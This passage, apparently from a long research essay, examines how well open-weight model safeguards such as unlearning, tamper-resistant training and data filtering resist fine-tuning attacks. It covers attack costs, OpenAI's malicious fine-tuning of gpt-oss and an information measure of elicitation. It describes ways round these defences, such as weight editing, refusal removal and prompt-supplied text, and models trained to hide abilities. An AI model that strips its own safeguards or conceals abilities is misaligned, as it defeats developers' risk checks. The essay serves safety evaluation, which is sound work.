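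O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up a document can also read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a long procedure spread over many papers, where the hard part is combining the information.

Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts the model's use of hazardous material from any source. Models with both defences resisted questions about the supplied summaries and were harder to manipulate with worked examples in the prompt. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries.

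The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train a model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users such as vaccine researchers. It could then switch off access at any time without retraining the model. This approach doesn't protect open-weight models if attackers can get the same documents elsewhere.

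### What an attacker has to pay

Researchers report resistance in training steps, examples or tokens, so the fairest way to compare the defences is to convert these into money.

A modern chip can go through Deeb and Roger's 628 short questions in seconds, so even dozens of passes should cost less than a dollar. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps cost tens of dollars, which would put the 500 steps for TAR at a few dollars. The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. That would cost $68 at the Olmo rate, but these chips were newer and probably more expensive. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the likely cost at about $200.

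| Defence | Parameters of the models tested | Computing cost it withstood | Cheapest known way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 7 to 8 billion | close to nothing | retraining on related facts, under $1 |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR, SEAM) | 1 to 8 billion | a few dollars (TAR) | editing the weights, with no training |
| Filtering the pretraining text | 6.9 billion | about $70 to $200 | supplying the text in the prompt |

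These rough figures cover computing but not the attacker's time and skill or the cost of finding suitable text, which could be the largest expense for a filtered subject. Filtering clearly costs more to undo, but $200 is also about what it cost to remove the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B in 2023. The attack on the filtered model used about 1/1,800 as much text as the model's pretraining, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone spent a few thousand dollars. A developer who wants to claim that a model resists an attack on that budget would have to test one.

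*TamperTest*, a testing framework, provides another common measure. It tests a model throughout the fine-tuning run, not only before and after, and summarises the results in a single number. This could distinguish a defence that weakens gradually from one that fails at a certain step, but anyone making a safety case would still have to convert the number into a budget.

All these tests used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, has 40 billion, and the largest language models have trillions. The price of an attack is

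cost = cost per step × number of steps needed

The cost per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If a larger model needed the same number of steps, the $200 attack would cost about $1,200 at 40 billion parameters and $29,000 at a trillion. But a larger model may learn the missing subject in fewer steps. According to the forum essay, there is no known rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size for any of these defences, so the $29,000 estimate could be much too high or too low.

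A model's size deters some attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect the risk to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But a price of $29,000 would be a barrier only to the first attacker, who could then share the altered model.

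## Testing a model by fine-tuning it for the worst case

Defences that hold only against low-budget attacks give a developer little evidence about attackers with larger budgets, but the developer can attack the model before releasing it. In worst-case fine-tuning, an evaluator trains the model to be as dangerous as possible and measures the result. This tests the ability claim directly, since the evaluator is looking for a procedure p within B that raises the score of p(M) above T.

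The outside testers of GPT-4 could not test it this way. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, one of them explains that they looked for mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove and corrected those by hand.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a full test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists undoing safety training and optimising a model for harmful uses as separate things an attacker can do with open weights.

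OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this, because they considered it far from the High threshold and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. They did not test this judgment, which is also an ability claim.

The attacker OpenAI simulated has strong technical skills, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is far larger than the $200 spent on attacks on filtered models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at the $2 rate used for Olmo 3. Even $1 million would pay for almost a quarter of that. OpenAI may have spent less on its own runs than the simulated attacker's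 budget.

The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, with the same internal system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, the researchers also trained it to search the web and to find errors in laboratory protocols. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
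|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | between the two |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | below |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | below |

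The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. A developer who tested only that version would not have learned that the model could outperform the experts after fine-tuning. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing.

Training did much less for cybersecurity. After the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, its score on professional-level ones it had not seen rose slightly, within the margin of error. On five practice networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints. Training had no refusals to remove, because the original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests. It mostly failed because it used time and tools poorly, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those general skills. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and several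 ways of choosing among multiple attempts, but none added more than four percentage points.

### Below o3, and below High

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below the High threshold in both fields. For biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth, a test of practical knowledge. In the model card, which covers a slightly later version, o3 leads on that test too. In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3 on the professional exercises. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

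The gap was less clear in a separate set of biology tests, which Wallace and colleagues ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when both could browse the web.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came close to gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned those models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overestimated the risk gpt-oss would add. The comparison does not show that gpt-oss is safe in absolute terms.

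The study also helps explain why filtering didn't seem to work for gpt-oss. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. To judge the effect of the halving, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no clear difference in biology performance. Halving the data is much weaker than removing every suspicious document, as the strictest version of *Deep Ignorance* did, so the two results don't conflict.

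### What the reviewers asked for

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. The company added training data on laboratory protocols, wrote a new test from protocols not available online, and reported separately how often the model failed because it refused.

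METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. According to METR, OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, though METR's table lists only eight as adopted. METR considers five of the urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, to provide clear criteria for classifying a model as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement and has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

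Without those thresholds, outsiders don't know T and can't check the ability claim. This matters because o3 may not have been far below High in biology. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The finding that o3 was below High therefore depended heavily on the fourth, the test on published protocols. A fine-tuned model that does nearly as well as o3 could also be close to the threshold, where small errors in the estimate matter most.

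The review was also narrow. METR considered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise, or what could happen if, for example, a biology start-up with a larger budget retrained the model heavily for its own work and published the result. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

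### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The testers' best score is only a lower bound on what fine-tuning within B can achieve, but the ability claim requires an upper bound. OpenAI's model card describes its cybersecurity results as likely lower bounds.

Simulated attacks on the weights usually give a better estimate of the worst case than ordinary tests do, because they raise the lower bound towards it. Tse and colleagues write that these attacks provide "tighter upper bounds", but calling the result an upper bound could lead a developer to treat the best attack found so far as the best one possible.

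With an additional argument, a developer can treat the testers' result as a reasonable upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. If 100 skilled contractors work full time on making a model dangerous, they probably have more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might try, so those terrorists are unlikely to do better. The argument depends on facts about people and resources, which the developer can at least investigate.

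The test supports OpenAI's conclusion fairly well for attackers in August 2025, few of whom could have matched the company's reinforcement learning. But Redwood Research points out that no team can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps publishing better methods. The weights of gpt-oss remain available, so an attacker can now fine-tune them with methods and teacher models that OpenAI didn't have when it ran the test.

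OpenAI's testers may also have missed something that was possible at the time. Wallace and colleagues say their tools were simple and their training data was fairly small, with no examples of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They also did not resume pretraining on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, though doing so might have added more than reinforcement learning did. Their simulated attacker could have paid for at least some of this, so even the claim for 2025 depends on how much these omissions mattered.

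### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

The lower bound would be more useful if success with known attacks predicted success with new ones. Che et al. (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested a version of this. They attacked models by changing their weights or activations, and found that the success rate of these attacks predicted how well prompt attacks would work, including ones they had held out when making the prediction. The estimates were conservative, tending to overstate the danger from prompts.

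This helps a company that keeps its weights private and wants to know what users could do through prompts. The ability claim requires a different prediction: how well a model will resist unknown attacks on its weights, given how well it resists known ones. Che et al. also found some evidence relevant to this. A few underlying factors account for much of how well models resist attacks, so a model that resists one kind will often resist others.

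Exceptions to such a pattern can be serious. SEAM was designed to resist fine-tuning, but Kuo and colleagues bypassed this resistance by erasing a single direction from the weights. Even accurate predictions don't give an upper bound on what an attack can achieve, because an attacker can choose the one that works best. Suppose a developer predicts that each of 20 new attacks will bring a model to 30 per cent, and that the errors are independent and typically about 5 points. The best of the 20 should reach about 39 per cent. The developer needs a margin large enough to cover that attack, and a larger one if attackers can try hundreds.

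### Beyond the tested budget

A developer who can't afford to test the attacker's full budget has to extrapolate. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent on a hazardous task after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 24 per cent after 1,000 and 28 per cent after 10,000. The threshold T is 50 per cent. The score rises by 4 points with each tenfold increase in data, so a straight line needs

(50 − 28) / 4 = 5.5

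further tenfold increases to reach the threshold. That is about 316,000 times as much data as in the largest test, or more than 3 billion examples, which seems comfortably out of reach.

Suppose that after somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 training examples, the model learns a method that solves 40 per cent of the problems it would otherwise have failed.

| Examples | Score on the straight line | Score with the jump |
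|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 32% | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | 36% | 62% |

The two columns agree for all three tests the developer ran, so no analysis of those scores could have distinguished them. A jump like this is plausible for tasks with many steps, where a model may fail almost every time until it does each step reliably.

Sampling noise can also make the forecast wrong. If each score comes from a fresh set of 250 questions, the data are consistent with a rise of almost 8 points per tenfold increase in data, instead of 4. The line would then reach 50 per cent with about 240 times as much data as the largest test used, rather than 316,000 times. When the threshold is this far away, running one more test with ten times as much data is more useful than fitting a more elaborate curve to the same three points.

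For its main cybersecurity scores, OpenAI's study gives the model 12 attempts at each exercise. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from a curve fitted to the results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional exercises. They think well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts when privately searching published code for vulnerabilities, but that needing so many would probably deter attacks on live systems, where failures might attract attention.

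Researchers have begun to measure how well such forecasts work on harmless tasks. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 30 tasks in fields such as law, medicine and customer service, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Performance on some tasks improved almost at once, while on others it hardly changed with small amounts of data and then improved sharply. Tasks with similar scores before fine-tuning could need very different amounts of data, so a developer can't infer g(B), the gain available to an attacker, from the released model's score.

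Je and Raffel then tried to predict each task's curve from 32 labelled examples without fine-tuning the model at all. They calculated how each example would change the weights and checked whether the changes pointed in similar directions. If they do, learning from one example should help with the others. The researchers summarise a curve by the area A under it, with both axes scaled to run from 0 to 1, and approximate the curve as

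share of the possible improvement = xᵖ, where p = (1 − A) / A

Here p is an exponent, not a fine-tuning procedure, and x is the position on a logarithmic scale of data. An A near 1 means a few examples are enough.

The average error in predicting A was 8.6 per cent, which can greatly change the estimate of how much data is needed. For a task with a true A of 0.6 and x running from 1 to 5,000 examples, the formula gives about 440 examples for 80 per cent of the possible improvement. If the prediction of A is 0.086 too high or too low, the estimate becomes about 190 or 830. An error of a factor of two is acceptable for a company planning how many examples to pay for, and perhaps for a safety case with a margin of several orders of magnitude. But the method assumes that a smooth curve describes the task and that little improvement remains after 5,000 examples, so it can't show what an attacker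 with a million examples would achieve.

### How much fine-tuning a danger test should include

Some people who work on these tests think fine-tuning should be standard. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate their models' risks if they don't train versions to do specific dangerous tasks. The author found that only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and found limited evidence that it had followed through. The gpt-oss study is evidence that it did so for one release. A reader who helped start this kind of testing in 2022 commented that he had warned his colleagues at the time that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

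The opposing view is that a tester with enough relevant data could raise almost any score. Training on a billion tokens of virology papers would probably improve a model's results on a virology test, even if its pretraining data already included those papers. If every model fails a safety test after this kind of training, the test can't help a company decide which models to release.

The strength of this objection depends on who can fine-tune the model. If customers can use it only through prompts, a score after heavy fine-tuning greatly overstates what they can do, and matters mainly if someone steals the model. For open weights, the objection mostly counts against the ability claim. By the approximation used earlier for legal thresholds, training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need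 about 290 hours, which costs less than $600 at $2 an hour. If this training raises the score above T, an attacker with $1,000 and the papers could do the same, and the developer should not make the claim.

The objection is stronger when a higher score doesn't reflect a greater danger. A model may learn the style of the questions, or facts that the test happens to cover, without becoming much more useful to someone in a laboratory. More fine-tuning makes this more likely, so testers need separate practical tasks that the training did not cover, like OpenAI's unpublished protocols. They should also report scores after different amounts of fine-tuning to show roughly where the claim stops being true, since a single score after unlimited training is not very informative.

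### Practice in 2026

OpenAI's framework calls for fine-tuning before an open release, while Anthropic's policy doesn't require it. In a framework from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues say that developers should treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step for frontier open-weight models. They want developers to judge these models by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of them, and to set lower thresholds of dangerous capability for them than for closed models.

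Z.AI did part of this with its own GLM-5.3. Because of the model's potential for misuse, the company first let selected security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework's account of this staged release doesn't mention fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence of a worst-case test.

Tse and colleagues also recommend new tests whenever a developer changes the training data, tools or release method, and a periodic review of how risk accumulates across releases. Wallace and colleagues had raised the problem of accumulation in 2025. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, ten releases that each add 3 points raise the score by 30 without any developer having to justify the total.

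## Measuring in bits whether fine-tuning surfaced or taught an ability

A worst-case test measures how well a model performs after fine-tuning, but a rise in its score from 20 to 60 per cent could come from surfacing a latent ability or teaching a new one. The number of training examples is also a poor guide, since one example may contain a single letter and another a page of working. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead propose measuring excess description length (EDL), the number of bits of generalizable information that a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data.

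### Prediction as compression

If a program can predict which answers are likely, it can give those answers short codes and keep the long codes for surprises. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the ideal lengths. If a model gives an answer the probability p, the code for that answer takes

cost = −log₂ p bits

An answer with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, one with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. Apart from the choice of unit, this code length is the log loss, which supervised fine-tuning is designed to reduce. An ordinary training log therefore already contains the code lengths.

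Donoway and colleagues explain the next step using a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and have agreed on every detail of how to train it. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, and Bob decodes it with his copy. Both then train their copies on that example, which keeps them identical, and use the updated model for the next answer. By the end, Bob has the fine-tuned model, although Alice never sent him any weights. Statisticians call this prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential".

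The total number of bits Alice sends is the minimum description length, or MDL:

MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

n is the number of examples, and ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode answer i just before the model trains on it. If training uses batches, Alice encodes each whole batch before the model updates on it. Despite the name, MDL is the minimum only for this model and this training method.

Some of those bits have nothing to do with learning. If every question has two equally good answers, no amount of training will let the model predict which one comes next, so each answer will always cost at least 1 bit. EDL subtracts the cost that remains after training:

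EDL = MDL − n × L

L is the final model's average cost per answer on new examples from the same source. The same quantity is the sum of each answer's excess over that final cost:

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Only the first pass through the data counts towards MDL, because Alice has nothing new to send in later passes. The extra training may still lower L, which raises EDL because the model has learned more from the same answers.

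An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss any setting of the weights could reach. Nobody knows that value for a real language model, so Donoway and colleagues replaced it with the loss a tester can measure.

### Two models that end equally good

Suppose a model already has an ability but doesn't show it. Someone fine-tunes it on four examples, whose answers cost 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, and the final loss is 0.2 bits. Then

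MDL = 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.0 bits

EDL = 3.0 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.2 bits

Another model lacks the ability and has to learn it from 1,000 examples. The cost of an answer falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.2 bits, so the average is 1.1 bits, and the final loss is again 0.2. Then

MDL = 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 bits

EDL = 1,100 − 1,000 × 0.2 = 900 bits

Both models start at 2.0 bits and end at 0.2, so testing them before and after training would show no difference. But the one that had to learn the ability absorbed about 400 times as much information. Dividing EDL by the 1.8-bit drop in loss gives about 1.2 for the latent ability and 500 for the missing one. This is the number of examples the model would have used up if it had stayed at its starting loss and then improved all at once.

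Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL changes with the amount of data. Suppose someone repeats both runs with different numbers of examples, the losses follow the same paths, and neither falls below 0.2 bits.

| Examples | Latent ability: EDL | Per example | Missing ability: EDL | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 bits | 0.22 | 0.1 bits | 0.01 |
| 100 | 2.2 bits | 0.022 | 9 bits | 0.09 |
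| 1,000 | 2.2 bits | 0.0022 | 900 bits | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 bits | 0.00022 | 900 bits | 0.09 |

EDL per example keeps falling for the latent ability because the extra examples add nothing. For the missing ability, it rises while the model is learning and falls only when nothing is left to learn. Donoway and colleagues treat an early rise as the sign of teaching and a steady fall as the sign of elicitation.

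A small EDL suggests a latent ability only if the model has also improved a lot. After ten examples, the model that lacks the ability has barely begun to learn, so it has absorbed less information than the model that has the ability.

### Random answers and negative values

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to explain what counts as information in EDL. In the simplest, each answer is chosen at random from a fixed number of options. With four options, each answer takes 2 bits to encode however long the model trains, so 100 examples give an MDL of 200 bits. Answers to new questions also take 2 bits each, so EDL is 200 − 100 × 2 = 0. The model may have memorised all 100 answers, but it has learned nothing that helps with new questions.

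Testers can check their measurements by shuffling the answers in a real dataset and confirming that EDL falls to about zero. It may not reach exactly zero, because shuffling preserves how often each answer occurs and what answers look like, which a model can still learn. As *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* points out, examples in a prompt can make the task and its format clearer to a model even if their labels are random.

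Memorising can also make EDL negative. If the model becomes so confident in its memorised answers that new ones cost 2.5 bits, EDL is 200 − 250 = −50 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that this can't happen on average if no update is expected to make the model worse at predicting new examples. Let L₀ be the expected loss on new examples before training, L₁ the expected loss after the first example, and so on. With L as the expected final loss,

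expected EDL = (L₀ − L) + (L₁ − L) + … + (Lₙ₋₁ − L)

Under this condition the loss never rises during training, so none of the terms is negative. The proof also requires the training and test examples to be independent draws from the same source. Making the updates too large or training too long on a small dataset can break the first condition. A single measurement can also come out slightly below zero by chance.

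### One example, rare questions and many parts

One example can surface a whole ability if it settles which of several rules the model should follow. Donoway and colleagues mention the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses. One example response shows which kind the user wants, and the model can then give that kind of response to every later question.

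Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and each predicts a different answer to the first question. The right answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode. It leaves only one possible rule, so later answers take 0 bits and EDL is 3 bits. Even a yes-or-no answer can provide 3 bits, if seven of the rules predict "no" and the answer is "yes". Donoway and colleagues cap a single example's contribution at the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. That cap holds on average, but a single surprising answer can exceed it.

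Knowledge about rare questions contributes little to EDL. If a rule saves Δ bits on a share π of all questions, it saves π × Δ bits per question on average. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1 per cent of questions saves an average of only 0.05 bits per question, even if those are the questions that matter.

Other tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose there are K of them, each example is about one piece chosen at random, and a single example is enough to save Δ bits on every later question about the same piece. The expected EDL is then approximately

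KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

If there are 100 pieces and each saves 2 bits, the model absorbs about 1 bit from 10 examples, 53 bits from 100 and almost all of the 200 bits from 1,000. EDL per example starts low because each piece helps with only 1 per cent of new questions, so the final loss stays high early on. This figure peaks at 0.6 bits after 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83 of the pieces, and falls to 0.2 bits by 1,000.

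A model may also have to learn how to present an answer, for example by starting with "The answer is". It usually learns this from a few examples, long before it gets the answers right. EDL per example can therefore fall early on and then rise as the ability develops. A tester who stopped during the fall could mistake a missing ability for a latent one. To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

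The toy models are much simpler than real fine-tuning, where tasks mix format with ability and a language model isn't limited to a short list of rules.

### Experiments on real models

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. This fits the finding in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that training a tiny number of parameters can recover much of a model's performance.

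In January, Donoway and colleagues had previewed the results of a companion study, apparently the same one. It covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. On arithmetic and reasoning tasks, as the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily if the ability was latent and rose at first if the model had to learn it.

To test whether prior knowledge causes this difference, the researchers changed what the model knew. Comparing different tasks wouldn't have been enough, because the unfamiliar tasks may just be harder. They taught the model a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured EDL on a related task. The pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to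 nearly zero, as the toy model predicts.

The experiment with prior teaching is the best evidence that EDL tracks whether an ability is latent, because the researchers knew what they had taught the models. But a skill that researchers have just taught, like a password-locked ability, may be easier to surface than one a model picked up in pretraining. The models were also small, and none of the tasks listed is hazardous.

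The companion study also measured when LoRA starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicited abilities, and at more than 1 bit per parameter for taught abilities. Rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, which would put the first threshold between about 30,000 and 300,000 bits and the second above about 3 million.

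The higher threshold may reflect a limit on storage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, though they studied whole models rather than LoRA's added matrices. The lower threshold can't be that kind of limit, since the same parameters hold far more when the ability is new. Perhaps eliciting an existing ability requires little new information. Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis for both thresholds is an open question, so bits per parameter alone aren't yet enough to classify an ability.

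### A small value as evidence

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on four examples of a hazardous task, and the model's score rises above the threshold T. That refutes the ability claim for any budget that covers four examples, and the developer doesn't need to calculate EDL to know this. But if the EDL is 2.2 bits, the developer can also infer that the model almost certainly had the ability before fine-tuning, so other prompts, methods or related examples might surface it too.

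This conclusion depends on what the questions contain. Bob has the questions and the training method from the start, so EDL doesn't count any information in them. If each question came with a chapter from a manual, a few bits could be enough to train a model to copy answers from the chapter, even if it had never known the subject. Testers therefore have to keep the knowledge they are testing for out of the questions, just as Greenblatt and colleagues don't allow a dictionary in the prompt when testing whether a model can translate.

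A lower loss also doesn't guarantee greater ability. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out examples fell. They got better at predicting the text of a solution but not at solving problems. So a safety case would have to report the task score along with the number of bits.

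A small EDL can be hard to measure precisely. If the number of bits needed to encode an answer typically varies by 1 bit between questions, an average over 100 test questions will be off by about 0.1 bits. The formula for EDL multiplies this error by the number of training examples. With four examples the error is 0.4 bits, but with 1,000 it is 100 bits, far more than the 2.2 bits the tester is trying to measure. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting the uncertainty, especially for small datasets. Someone looking for a latent ability should begin with very few training examples or use a very large test set.

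### Why a large value offers little reassurance

EDL depends on the training method. Suppose the person testing for the latent ability makes much smaller updates, so that the model needs 100 examples for every one it needed before. It now sees 100 answers at 2.0 bits, 100 at 0.5, 100 at 0.3 and 100 at 0.2. MDL is 300 bits, and the final loss accounts for 400 × 0.2 = 80 of them. EDL is therefore 220 bits, a hundred times its earlier value, although the model and its ability are the same.

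A model that has learned to hide an ability can also produce a large EDL. Encoding the right answer takes 2 bits when a model guesses among four options, but 6.6 bits when it has learned to avoid that answer and gives it a probability of only 1 per cent. If 300 examples brought this evenly down to 0.2 bits, EDL would be about 960 bits, more than in the invented case of teaching. A few hundred examples is realistic, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed about that many to unlock the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

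The measured EDL is therefore only an upper limit on the information the model needs, just as the resources used in a successful attack are only an upper limit on B*. A different method might achieve the same result with much less information.

The upper limit may often be far too high. *Requential Coding* points out that prequential coding encodes the exact sequence of training data, no matter how much the model learns from it. In the paper's alternative, a teacher model selects training samples from those the student model would produce. The code records only these selections, which require bits only where the two models disagree, and it is often orders of magnitude shorter than the prequential code. This objection applies mainly to MDL, because EDL subtracts the code length that remains after training. But EDL still starts from the prequential total, and it includes any extra bits that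 result from slow learning.

Even an exact figure in bits would not measure the money and time an attack requires. The 900 bits in the invented case of teaching are about 113 bytes, less than a short text message, but the attacker has to obtain the 1,000 examples that contain them. If the examples are school mathematics problems, he can download them for free. If each one reports the result of a laboratory experiment, collecting them could take years. Donoway and colleagues argue that a lower information barrier means an ability is easier to elicit, given equal compute and final performance. This comparison is useful in a safety case, but the developer still has to find out how hard it is to obtain suitable examples.

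### Measuring EDL on a hazardous task

To measure EDL, a tester needs correct answers to the hazardous task, some for training and others for the final test, and such answers are often scarce.

Donoway and colleagues define EDL for supervised fine-tuning and leave other kinds of training to later work. This is a serious gap, because Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of a hidden coding ability with reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score attempts. Thinking Machines calculated a figure of 320,000 bits for a run on mathematics problems, but it can't stand in for EDL. It measures the information that the scores supplied, whereas EDL is meant to measure what the model absorbed and can use on new problems.

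Averaging can also hide important changes in ability. If a tester measures EDL on general science questions and only 1 in 100 is hazardous, a large improvement on the hazardous ones will barely affect the result. The tester can avoid this by using only hazardous questions, but the same problem can occur within a single answer. A long procedure may take hundreds of bits to encode, while the one quantity that determines whether it works takes only a few. A model that learned everything except that quantity could therefore have a much larger EDL than one that learned only that quantity.

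For now, EDL is probably most useful for comparing models trained on the same examples with the same method, which Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping fixed for such comparisons. A developer that has filtered hazardous text out of pretraining data could fine-tune a filtered and an unfiltered model and record how many bits each absorbs in reaching the same final loss. If the filtered model absorbs hardly more bits than the unfiltered one, the filter has probably left much of the ability in place. A large difference would suggest that the filter removed something the model then had to learn during fine-tuning, though an attacker might still find a faster way to teach it.

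## What existing theories of fine-tuning predict, and what a bound would need

A tester can calculate EDL only after a fine-tuning run. To rule out attacks that nobody has tried, a developer needs a theory that gives a lower bound on B*, the smallest budget that breaks the ability claim. If a theory showed that no attack costing less than $100,000 could raise the score above T, the claim would hold against anyone with less than that to spend.

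Theorists have mostly asked why fine-tuning succeeds with so little data. Their answers tend to be upper bounds on the amount of data or change needed. A low upper bound can show that the ability claim is false, but a high one doesn't show that it is true, because another method may need less.

### Fine-tuning as a straight line

The simplest theory treats a model's output as a linear function of its weights, at least close to where fine-tuning starts. Let f be one output for a fixed prompt, such as the log-odds that the model refuses. The gradient ∇f lists how fast f changes as each weight changes. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, then

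f after ≈ f before + ∇f·Δ

The product ∇f·Δ can't be larger than |∇f| × |Δ|, where the bars stand for length. This looks like the bound a safety case needs. Suppose that for a model with 8 billion parameters, the log-odds of refusal, f, are 5 (a probability of 99.3 per cent) and |∇f| is 50 (an invented value). To bring the model to even odds, fine-tuning has to lower f by 5, so Δ must have a length of at least 5/50 = 0.1.

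That distance is tiny when spread across 8 billion weights. The square root of 8 billion is about 89,000, so each weight has to change by only about 0.1/89,000, or roughly a millionth. A run that changed every weight by 0.00001 would cover a distance of 0.9, and the bound would allow f to fall by 45.

A fall of 45 requires Δ to point exactly against the gradient. If Δ had the same length but a random direction, f would typically change by about 0.0005, so the bound is about 90,000 times too loose for random changes. A customer's ordinary data will have an effect somewhere between these extremes, and the bound doesn't show where. The bound is nearly accurate at first for an attacker who trains on the request in question, because gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, but in that case it only confirms that a tiny change is enough.

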